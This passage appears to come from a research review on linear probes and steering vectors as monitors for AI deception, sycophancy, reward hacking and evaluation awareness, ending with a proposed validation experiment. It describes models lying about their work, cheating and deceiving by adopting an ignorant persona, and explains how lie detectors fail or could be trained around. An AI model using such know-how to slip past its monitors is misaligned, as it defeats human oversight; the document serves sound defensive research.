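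A direction learned from the model's own answers was more selective. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer each of 4,000 factual questions six times. Their direction was the difference in mean activations between questions it never got right and questions it got right at least once. Steering towards "unknown" turned 44% of the model's uncertain errors into refusals to answer, along with 5% of its confident errors and 7% of its correct answers. A random direction that disturbed the model equally turned only 7% of the uncertain errors into refusals. The questions and the intervention differ from those in *Concept Tokens*, and the model had declined to answer most of the questions it never got right, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence in favour of training on behaviour.

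### Recognising a concept and choosing the next word

A detector may correctly detect a concept that is represented in the model but doesn't affect its behaviour. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means detectors for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models. For each text, they used a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution to trace the features that contributed to the detector's score and those that contributed to the choice of next token. They then removed either the features found in only one of these sets or the features shared by both.

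The table gives the detector's average score in Gemma-2-2B for three of the concepts, with the share of next tokens that changed in brackets.

| Concept | Nothing removed | Features feeding only the detector removed | Features feeding only the next token removed | Features feeding both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
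| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that encoding a concept and generating output use non-overlapping circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation). The features that fed only the detector and those that fed only the next token are separate by definition, and about 166 to 195 features fed both. Removing these shared features changed many of the next tokens. The overlap matters most for truthfulness, the concept closest to lying, because the shared features account for most of that detector's score.

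The next word is also a narrow measure of behaviour, because it can change without the model becoming more or less honest. For example, a model can choose a different word and still carry on with a deceptive plan. The results from the second model, Llama-3.2-1B, add little evidence about truthfulness, because the detector was right only 55% of the time on that model.

The traces also show what each detector had learned. Two features in the first layer, which respond to slurs and insults, contributed much of the toxicity score. The most informative feature for sentiment fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably marks the text as a film review. One of the main features for truthfulness responded to the names of cities and countries. Before relying on a deception detector, a builder could trace it in this way and might find that it depends on words like "secret"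 and "betray".

When a model is told to lie, a truth detector and the model's output share some of their top features, but not most. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told the chat-tuned Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements incorrectly. They ranked the model's sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with a truth detector, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the detector and 1% for random features.

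Almost all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate. The intervention therefore changed the model's answers without making it honest. The features that ranked highly only for the detector moved the detector's score about five times as much as the shared features did, but changed fewer answers.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports a larger comparison, covering 950 concepts and four ways of making steering vectors in the chat-tuned Gemma-2-2B. If a vector represents its concept, the sparse-autoencoder features for that concept should be prominent in it. They appeared among a vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than expected by chance. The vectors with the largest effect on behaviour were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

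This could mean that the vectors work through some other mechanism, or that the features are a poor standard, as Wu and colleagues' results with features chosen by description suggest. The result is a reason not to treat successful steering as proof that a direction represents a concept, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

### Different directions for different jobs

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations are each 2 higher on average for lies than for honest replies. Within each group the numbers vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 3. The difference of means, (2, 2), weights them equally and reaches an AUROC of 0.81. The best linear detector divides each difference by the variance, which gives (2, 2/9),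 and reaches 0.93. It gives the second number little weight because that number is noisy. But the model may use both numbers, and steering along the detector's direction would hardly change the second.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions,

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the averages of the two groups, Σ records how much activations vary within a group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that avoids the noise, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that no direction could win just by pushing harder.

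In all three chat-tuned models, the best detectors of truthfulness and sentiment reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means. The best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

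An independent researcher extended the comparison to removing directions, which the researcher called silencing, using detectors of refusal and sycophancy in several open models. Nearly all the detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.91, and steering along their directions changed the behaviour steadily. Removing the directions gave mixed results. For refusal in Llama-3, removal worked with directions found by either difference of means or logistic regression. For sycophancy in the same model, it worked only with the difference-of-means direction. For refusal in Gemma-2, it worked only with the logistic regression direction, and removing the difference-of-means direction raised refusals by 3 percentage points.

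The researcher attributes this to the difference of means, which can include an unrelated property, such as formality, that happens to differ between the two groups. Removing the direction then deletes mostly that property. The researcher recomputed the Gemma-2 direction after correcting for the largest source of variation within the groups, and removing the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. Cases where removing a direction did not change the behaviour are less informative than cases where it did, because another copy of the information may have survived. The researcher also warns that later parts of the model could restore the removed information.

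In a similar experiment, a detector predicted when a model would cheat, but suppressing the detector's direction changed the rate of cheating by no more than 10 percentage points in five of six tests. Another direction, taken from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation, raised and lowered the rate in most tests. A direction learned from descriptions can therefore influence an agent's behaviour, as Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion directions did. This influence does not establish whether the direction from the stories could have detected the cheating.

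### A working direction with the wrong name

A direction can influence behaviour even if it represents something other than the concept it is named after. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a set of directions in three chat-tuned models that seemed to represent whether a sum is correct, because changing the activations along them could correct the models' wrong judgements. On new sums, a detector reading those directions predicted the model's answers perfectly but could not distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a change in output cannot by itself establish what a direction represents.

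A detector of truth could make the same mistake. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that directions for correctness and safety mostly track how much probability the model assigns to an answer. They trained detectors on pairs of right and wrong answers, always labelling the right one as positive. When the right answers in the training pairs were more probable, the detectors picked right answers to new questions better than a simple baseline based on the model's probabilities, but when the wrong answers were more probable, they did worse than that baseline. Detectors trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to prefer the more probable one, still learned to pick right answers.

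Steering followed the same pattern in one of the models. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable.

Yu and colleagues used pretrained models and multiple-choice questions, so their account may not extend to a chat assistant's lies. If it does, a detector trained on true and false statements would catch a lie that differs from what the model would normally say. It would tend to miss the kind of lie developers have most reason to fear, one that training has made the model's most likely answer.

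### Whether monitoring needs a cause

A monitor arguably doesn't need to detect a concept that helps produce the behaviour, because it only has to raise the alarm at the right times. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and a detector that reads a side effect of lying could be just as useful as one that reads a cause. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, the best detectors were often not the best directions for steering.

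The objection is sound as long as conditions stay fixed. If a developer has tested a detector on the same model, with the same kind of users and system prompts, its measured accuracy is what matters. But a correlation can depend on conditions that nobody noticed. Several of the detectors that von Klinski and colleagues tested worked well at first, but stopped working well when the honest answer was also the disobedient one. Fine-tuning the model can also break a correlation.

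Relying on a detector is riskier when the language model is trained to lower the detector's score. Tiwari and colleagues found features that changed their detector's score a lot but the model's answers only slightly. Training could in principle adjust such features without reducing the lying, and the developer would conclude from the falling score that the model had become more honest.

Directions that affect behaviour don't necessarily stay stable across formats or models either. *Causality ≠ Invariance* studies directions that drive a model's performance on a task it has learned from examples in the prompt. These directions were nearly at right angles when the same task appeared as an open question and as multiple choice. Other directions represented the concept more consistently across the two formats, and came from largely different components. In Sadeghi and Becker's transfers between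 models, detectors kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect and did worse than the detector in 11 of 12 comparisons. Most of those comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance, but the results don't support the idea that directions which control behaviour transfer better.

Causal tests are therefore most useful for choosing between equally accurate detectors and for finding out why one has failed. They don't replace testing a detector on the behaviour itself, which is still needed whenever the model or its use changes. No published study seems to have run even the simplest causal test on a detector trained on definitions of deception, which would be to remove the detector's direction while a chat model is lying and check whether the lies stop.

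## How chat tuning affects a detector

Suppose a builder trains a detector on a base model reading definitions of lying, and a developer then applies it to a chat model answering a user. Training and use differ in four ways, and each could affect the scores differently.

| Change | Possible effect on the activations | Likely sign in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The direction for the concept turns, or its features respond to different inputs | AUROC falls, even on the original texts |
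| The chat format | Role markers and the system prompt shift all activations | All scores rise or fall together, so the old threshold fails |
| The speaker | The words now belong to the assistant, not to an author or a character | The detector flags lies by users and characters but misses the assistant's |
| Refusing and hedging | Many honest replies withhold or qualify information | Honest refusals cause false alarms, and hedged lies score low |

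A builder can avoid the change in weights by training the detector on the chat model's own activations, but the weights change again at the next model update. The other three changes remain if the training text is a plain definition or story.

### Old features, new inputs

Early evidence suggested that chat tuning leaves most of a model's features in place. In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle-layer activations of base models and used the autoencoders to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. When they replaced the activations in Mistral-7B's chat version with these reconstructions, the model predicted text almost as well as it did with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the chat version.

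The method also worked on a small Qwen model but failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. The researchers excluded exceptionally large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total, and ran their main tests on ordinary text without chat formatting. The autoencoders from both versions of Mistral did worse on instruction data.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) ran a similar test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from pretraining text to chat conversations increased by about 5% the share of variation that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. Moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so the new kind of text mattered more than the new weights. The Qwen models hardly changed, perhaps because their pretraining data already contained a lot of conversation.

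The 2024 researchers thought the autoencoders transferred because the two versions' activations were very similar. Galichin and colleagues found this explanation incomplete. When they ran the same text through both versions, the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on about 13% to 17% of tokens. The autoencoders still reconstructed the activations on these tokens well, but often used different features for each version. Of the features active in either version, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps existing features but changes when they fire, which they call feature drift.

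The study's main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. Of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones in the chat model, only five were also in the base model's top 64. Removing an approximate refusal direction built from the chat model's 64 features reduced the chat model's share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's 64 features reduced it only to about 70%.

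This is good evidence that features from the base model help produce refusals in the chat model. It is weaker evidence that tuning adds nothing new, because the best reconstruction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the full refusal direction. The comparison also mixes two of the four changes, since the chat model received each request in its chat template and the base model received it as plain text.

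Feature drift, a change in what a feature responds to, could cause a detector to make errors even if chat tuning removed no features. A feature that fires on text about dishonesty in the base model might fire on harmful requests in the chat model, and a dishonesty detector that relies on it would then flag refusals. Good average reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because an average over thousands of features can hide a change in the one direction a linear probe uses.

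### Detectors before and after further training

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared detectors in base and chat models. They trained linear probes on several kinds of true and false statements, including facts, logical inferences and statements that are true by definition, such as "A triangle has three sides". They then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. To collect these, they asked a model a science question, then asked it again after a user claiming expertise had stated a preferred answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer.

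The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen models.

The closest published evidence suggests that chat tuning weakens the transfer from statements to behaviour. The chat models still contained the relevant information, because a probe trained on all the datasets together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. However, none of the training statements defines lying, and a model that defers to a claimed expert may have changed its estimate of the right answer, in which case the new answer is sincere.

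Ying and colleagues also propose a better measure of how well two detectors align than the ordinary cosine. For directions *a* and *b*, it is

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

where Σ records how the activations vary over the test data. This is the correlation between the two detectors' scores on that data, so directions in which the activations barely vary hardly count. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

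Further training can also turn a detector's direction in a model that is already chat-tuned. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth detectors on Llama 3.3 70B before and after three kinds of fine-tuning:

| Further training | Cosine between the old and new truth directions |
|---|---|
| 300 answers in the voice of a historical figure | 0.97 in one analysis, 0.82 in another |
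| Bad medical advice, which made the model misbehave on unrelated subjects too | 0.58 |
| A character's written constitution and self-descriptions | 0.40 |

Under the earlier angle formula, a detector that starts with an AUROC of 0.98 would fall to about 0.89 at a cosine of 0.58 and 0.80 at a cosine of 0.40. These figures are rough because the formula uses the ordinary cosine.

After the character training, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. A newly trained detector gave lower truth scores to facts that people in the character's era would have rejected, but the original detector did not show this drop. After the training on medical advice, however, the original detector picked up the model's shift towards false claims at least as strongly as the new one did. A direction that has turned after tuning is therefore a reason to test the detector again,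 but it doesn't prove that the detector has failed.

Fine-tuning may also change what a direction does. The independent researcher who tested removing directions reports that fine-tuning, too, can separate a detector's accuracy from its control over the behaviour. The researcher mentions this experiment only in passing and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence by itself. Relatedly, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

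### Simulated drift

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a more alarming claim. The researchers trained logistic regression to recognise the toxic comments in a set of 10,000 online comments. The detector's inputs, which the paper calls embeddings, are last-token activations from two Qwen language models, rescaled to length one. The researchers then added random noise to the activations, without updating either model, and applied the same detector. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50 at a noise level of 0.02.

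In the abstract listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Sahoo and colleagues equate this noise level with a turn of about 1°, but their formula for random noise implies about 31°. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the activation's 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Because the activation has length 1, noise of that length turns it by about 31°.

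Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the method. In one version of the test, the researchers add the same small vector to every activation. That should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and hardly change their order, yet they report that AUROC fell to around chance here too.

Sahoo and colleagues also report that instruction-tuned models separate toxic from harmless comments about 20% less well than base models. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a tuned model with 4 billion, so size or another difference between the models may explain the result. They also acknowledge that real updates may change activations differently from the noise they used to simulate them. The study is therefore weak evidence of how chat tuning or model updates affect a detector.

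When the detector's accuracy had dropped to 51.7%, its average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer who monitored only confidence could have missed the failure.

### The chat format

Sturgeon and colleagues tested the effect of the chat format with the weights fixed. They trained a truth detector on plain statements and applied it to new statements inside the chat template. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 in Qwen 3 8B. Detectors tested on plain text scored about 0.98.

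At layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, the detector did no better than chance in the chat template. A builder who chose a layer using plain text might therefore pick one that fails in conversation. The template also shifted the scores overall, so a threshold set on plain text would be wrong even at a layer where the detector still ranks examples correctly.

A simple remedy may be to put the training text in a chat format. In von Klinski and colleagues' persona tests on the same model, the detector trained on true and false statements did much better when those statements were in a chat format. A builder can format definitions this way just as easily, although nobody seems to have measured whether this helps a detector of deception.

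Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, but moving them to the assistant's turn did not significantly change the findings. So for simple factual claims, it seems to matter little whose turn contains the statement. Deception is harder to detect because it also depends on what the speaker is trying to do.

### The assistant as a character

According to the Persona Selection Model, a theory Anthropic researchers set out in February 2026, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If this is right, a detector trained on other characters' lies might also work on the assistant, as emotion directions derived from stories appear to do.

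*Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the idea that the assistant is related to characters in fiction. When a model is trained on stories in which different characters react to a trigger in different ways, its assistant behaves like the characters that resemble it more. In one test, the trigger was a sentence forbidding the assistant to recommend something, and the effect appeared in the assistant's first reply. Although the experiment tested what a model learns to do rather than what a detector can recognise, it suggests that someone building a detector should write training stories about characters who resemble an assistant, such as advisers and AI systems.

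In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tested detectors built from characters. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and found the directions along which the characters differed most. The leading direction cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default assistant fell close to the honest group.

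The leading direction also detected deception to some extent in five other datasets, without any labelled examples from them. Mahadik and Skapars then trained detectors that used only each reply's position along the top three directions. For most pairs of datasets, these transferred better than detectors trained on the full activations, though some lost accuracy on the dataset they were trained on. The results also held in a second model with 8 billion parameters.

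This shows that other characters' conduct can help a detector recognise the model's lies in new settings. But the model was told to act out those characters, which is different from reading a story about them, and at least one of the test datasets also contained lies told on instruction. Both models were small by current standards.

Preference detectors also transfer between characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained detectors to predict one character's preferences and tested them on others, using seven characters that included the assistant. The detectors transferred between every pair better than the similarity of the characters' preferences would explain. Their directions were only weakly aligned, so here too the ordinary cosine understates how much two detectors have in common.

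A detector built from contrasting characters may measure which character the model is playing instead of whether its current statement is a lie. Because the assistant sits among the honest characters, one that told a single lie while remaining otherwise polite and helpful could then score as low as an honest one. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) mentions a further difficulty from the work on persona selection. A model could deceive a user by switching to an ignorant character who sincerely doesn't know the answer, so that no character in the conversation lies.

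A detector of false statements depends less on the character the model plays. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to speak as figures such as Darwin and measured how it represented false claims the figure would have believed. On a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones, these claims averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the figure would also have accepted. The model could therefore speak as Darwin without fully representing his false beliefs as true. A truth detector could still recognise many falsehoods when the model plays a character, but it would also flag harmless role-play.

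### Refusals and hedged answers

Chat tuning teaches a model to decline some requests and to qualify many of its answers. An honest refusal withholds information, as a lie by omission does, so a detector trained on descriptions of concealment may flag it. The stock phrases of a refusal could also trigger the detector, because the detectors in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* depended heavily on revealing words. Definitions and stories rarely contain these phrases, so the detector has had little chance to learn that they don't indicate concealment.

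Hedging could cause a detector to miss deception. If an assistant has information that a product is dangerous but tells a customer that it "may not suit everyone", the statement is true but misleading. A detector trained on plain falsehoods might not flag it.

Lies about dangerous subjects seem especially hard to detect with general training data. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that two detectors failed to detect the lies in a Liars' Bench dataset that uses questions about hazardous knowledge. One was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the other used the model's activations at the answer "No" to "Was your last response deceptive?". Only a detector trained on the benchmark itself detected these lies.

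A builder can reduce the false alarms by adding honest refusals and hedged answers to the negative examples. The chat model can write these, and collecting them doesn't require any recorded lies. Adding them would not help the detector catch lies it already misses.

### Testing the detector after an update

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining a detector after every model update. Testing it first is more informative, because the test can also show what has gone wrong. A developer should do this whenever the weights, the chat template or the standard system prompt changes:

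1. Run the same labelled conversations through the old and new models, keeping the format fixed, and compare the detector's AUROC. The words are identical, so any change comes from the weights.
2. Have the new model answer a fixed set of prompts in the format that users will get, and label its replies. Include prompts that lead to refusals, hedged answers, role-play and harmless talk about deception.
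3. Apply the current threshold to these replies. Measure the share of lies caught and the false-alarm rate, and calculate a separate false-alarm rate for refusals.
4. Train a second detector on the new model's activations, using the original training texts, and measure the correlation between its scores and the old detector's.

If AUROC has not dropped but the false-alarm rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough. If the old detector has become worse and the second one does well, the direction has probably moved, and the second detector should replace the old one. If both do badly, retraining on the same texts won't help, and the builder needs a different layer or different examples.

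The replies need labels, because neither the detector's average confidence nor the number of alarms can show whether its judgements are still correct. The test also needs many replies. If the rate of false alarms is really 1%, a test with 1,000 honest replies will usually produce between 4 and 16 alarms, so a doubling of the rate could easily go unnoticed. With 10,000 honest replies, the usual range is 80 to 120, and a doubling would be obvious.

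## An experiment that would settle the question

Published studies already contain most of the methods needed to compare a detector trained on definitions with one trained on the behaviour. The design below combines these methods. Its numbers, such as ten wordings per source, are proposals a team could change before starting.

### Concepts, sources and situations

The experiment should cover several concepts, because a result for lying alone might not hold for others. It could test lying about one's own work, sycophancy, reward hacking and apologising. Chat models sometimes do the first three without being instructed to, and each can be checked. Lies about work can be checked against the log of what the agent ran, sycophancy against the answer the model gave before the user stated an opinion, and reward hacking with a test that no honest solution can pass.

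Apologising is an easy case, because definitions of an apology and real apologies share words such as "sorry" and "regret". If a detector trained on definitions can't recognise even an apology, something is probably wrong with the procedure, and its failures on the other concepts mean little.

For each concept, the team gathers examples from five sources: definitions, stories, the chat model's statements about itself, instructed behaviour and uninstructed behaviour. Each source supplies ten wordings or situations for training and five more for testing. For lying, the team collects fifteen definitions from dictionaries, legal texts and philosophers, which a language model expands into short explanatory texts. The team also collects fifteen situations in which the chat model lies without being told to, for example by reporting results for a test it skipped. The negative examples are definitions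 of other things in the same style, or honest replies to the same prompts.

Each wording or situation gets its own detector, trained on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. An eleventh detector for each source is trained on ten positive and ten negative examples from each of the ten wordings or situations, so its training data is more varied but no larger. With four concepts and five sources, that makes 220 detectors. Linear probes take little compute to train, so most of the work is in collecting the uninstructed behaviour, which requires 1,000 verified cases per concept for training and perhaps 200 for testing. With 200 lies and 200 honest replies, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, or more if replies to the same situation resemble each other.

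Training on equal numbers of examples shows which source is more useful per example. But definitions are easier to collect than examples of lying, so the team should also train detectors on much larger sets of definitions. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their detectors were still improving at about 153,000 training conversations, so more data might compensate for a less suitable source.

Each detector is then tested on new examples from all five sources. This gives a grid of 25 results per concept, a larger version of Kumar's grid for three kinds of lie. The main question is whether detectors trained on definitions recognise uninstructed behaviour, and the other results help to explain the answer. If a detector trained on definitions recognises instructed lies but misses uninstructed ones, it depends on something the instruction adds. If it fails even on stories about liars, it has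 probably learned little beyond the style of definitions.

### Why one wording is not enough

The best measurement of how much wording matters comes from work on another concept, evaluation awareness, which means that a model detects when it is being tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six prompts telling a model that it was being tested and six telling it that it was in ordinary use. One test prompt describes supervisors watching the session for departures from expected standards, and one ordinary-use prompt describes an app passing on a user's request. Pairing each test prompt with each ordinary-use prompt gave 36 pairs, all used with the same tasks. Noël computed a difference-of-means direction from each pair.

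Two directions from the same prompt pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so a single task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. If one wording happened to give the ideal direction, with an AUROC of 0.98, then by the earlier angle formula a typical direction from another wording would have an AUROC of about 0.78.

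Noël also scored each direction on 400 separate prompts, using the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer as the score. Other researchers had used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, score and model size were positively correlated for 21 of the 36 prompt pairs and negatively correlated for the other 15. The correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, so a researcher who picked a single pair could have concluded either that awareness rises with model size or that it falls.

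The next step was to divide the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, among the things that had varied. Only 0.8% of it was due to consistent differences between the models. A reliability coefficient expresses what this means for anyone comparing models:

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘ𝓌/*k* + σ²ₘᵢ/*n* + σ²ᵣ/(*kn*))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance due to the models, σ²ₘ𝓌 and σ²ₘᵢ measure how much the differences between models depend on the wording and the test items respectively, and σ²ᵣ is the residual variance. There are *k* wordings and *n* item samples. A coefficient of 1 means that repeating the study would rank the models in the same way, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly due to which wordings and items happened to be chosen.

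With one wording and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Adding items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because the wording term would stay the same size. It would rise towards 0.541 if wordings were added without limit, which is still below the conventional standard of 0.80. However, Noël calculates that about nine wordings would reach the standard if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. A later set of OLMo-2 models gave a figure of ten, so this design uses ten wordings.

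The 0.8% and the coefficients come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters, and in other sets of models the starting coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263. The comparison of directions covered ten models, all of them small. Nearly all of the work concerns awareness of being tested, and one author wrote all the prompts, which may differ from each other more than researchers' prompts normally do. The coefficient measures how reliably a study ranks models, so a low value doesn't mean that the detectors fail to recognise the concept.

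Natarajan and colleagues found similar evidence for deception. They trained 2,000 detectors on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the true facts that followed them, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The layer's share is small partly because the study compared only three layers in Gemma, all in the middle or later part of the model.

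Many studies still rely on a single direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for instance, builds one from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. It keeps these pairs separate from its four test datasets, which is good practice, but with only one direction, we can't tell how much the result would change with different wording.

The analysis also has to account for how the materials were combined. When Noël treated the 36 pairs as unrelated prompts instead of combinations of six and six, the coefficient for the full study rose from 0.257 to 0.629. The same mistake is possible here if several wordings share a situation, or several situations share a definition.

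### Mention and behaviour

High accuracy on more definitions of lying can't show whether a detector recognises lying or only text about it, because the definitions contain no lies by the model. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately built detectors that relied on spurious cues, and these were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates the problem with a game. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the answer the model should give, so a detector trained only on those conversations could be tracking either the bit or the answer. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to every rival. On conversations with rivals, the detector trained only on ally conversations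 then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, meaning it almost always ranked the two values the wrong way round. A detector trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the better detector had about twice as many training examples. Equal sample sizes would avoid this problem. The prompt also stated the bit, so the detector may have detected a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. But the experiment shows that the information can still be present when the score is reversed.

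Mixed training isn't available for definitions, since they contain no behaviour to mix in. The test set therefore has to separate mention from behaviour. The central test uses four kinds of conversation, depending on whether the text mentions the concept and whether the model shows the behaviour. The following flag rates are invented to show how to read the result:

| | The model lies | The model is honest |
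|---|---|---|
| The conversation mentions lying | 92% | 85% |
| The conversation doesn't mention lying | 12% | 1% |

This detector responds mainly to mentions of lying. A mention raises the flag rate by 80 points when the model lies (92 − 12) and by 84 points when it is honest (85 − 1), an average of 82. Lying itself raises the rate by 7 points with a mention (92 − 85) and by 11 without one (12 − 1), an average of 9.

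A conventional test could easily miss this. If every lie in the test came from a conversation about lying and every honest reply came from an ordinary one, the detector would catch 92% of the lies and flag only 1% of the honest replies. Even within the bottom row, AUROC could look good. If scores were normally distributed, flag rates of 12% for lies and 1% for honest replies would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.79, although the detector misses seven lies in eight.

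A pattern close to the invented one has occurred in practice. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested detectors of evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that differed in whether they came from a test and whether they had the rigid format of a benchmark. The usual training data compare benchmark questions with casual user requests, so every test prompt has the benchmark format and no other prompt does. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector classified as tests.

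| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Ordinary request, benchmark format | Ordinary request, casual format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

By the same arithmetic, format had an average effect of about 97 points on the conventional detector, and whether the prompt was a test had an effect of about 2. For the detector trained on all four kinds, the figures were about 3 and 96. Part of this improvement may come from recognising the datasets, because the second detector's test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. This is a good reason to reserve whole situations for testing, not just individual examples.

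### Filling the four groups

The team can assign mentions at random. It would take a finished conversation, insert a mention of lying into an earlier turn, and run the model over both versions. The reply stays the same in both because a mention might otherwise change the behaviour, for example by making the model more honest. The team would also use a smaller set of newly generated replies to check whether the editing affects the scores.

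The team can't assign behaviour this way, but it can collect lies and honest answers to the same prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions to which a model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. They added a hint that pushed it towards another answer, then sampled up to 16 replies per question to find one that followed the hint and one that didn't. This left 197 to 601 questions per model. Since both replies answer the same prompt, a detector can't infer the label from the prompt.

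The honest conversations that mention lying need to be as varied as the ones that contain lies. They should include refusals, help with an essay on perjury, and system prompts that forbid deception. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) adds several useful cases in which the model produces a falsehood without trying to fool anyone. In one, an actor rehearses a student's false excuse, and in another the model translates an employee's lie into Spanish.

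They applied two of Apollo's detectors for Llama 3.3 70B to these cases. Both detectors flagged 87% to 100% of the examples in four groups, including sarcasm, recited lines and a game of giving only wrong answers. Their false-alarm rates were below 36% on translation and paraphrase. On answers in the voice of a medieval peasant, the detector trained on role-play flagged 96% and the one trained on instructed facts flagged 4%. These results cover only two detectors in one model, but they show that testing on a single kind of harmless falsehood would give a misleading false-alarm rate.

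Part of the test should also keep the reply's wording constant. An agent can say "All the tests passed" whether or not the log shows that they did, so a reader can't tell from that sentence alone if it is a lie. But a reader who sees the whole conversation can still check the log. To remove that clue too, the team can use models fine-tuned to have different hidden goals that give the same denial, as Hollinsworth's group did. Similarly, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) forces models with different secret words to give the same neutral reply, so any information about the secret has to come from their activations.

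Jayabahu points out that the prompt completely determines a model's activations at the end of the prompt. Two identical prompts in the same model therefore give the detector identical inputs at that position, even if sampling later leads to a lie in one case and an honest answer in the other.

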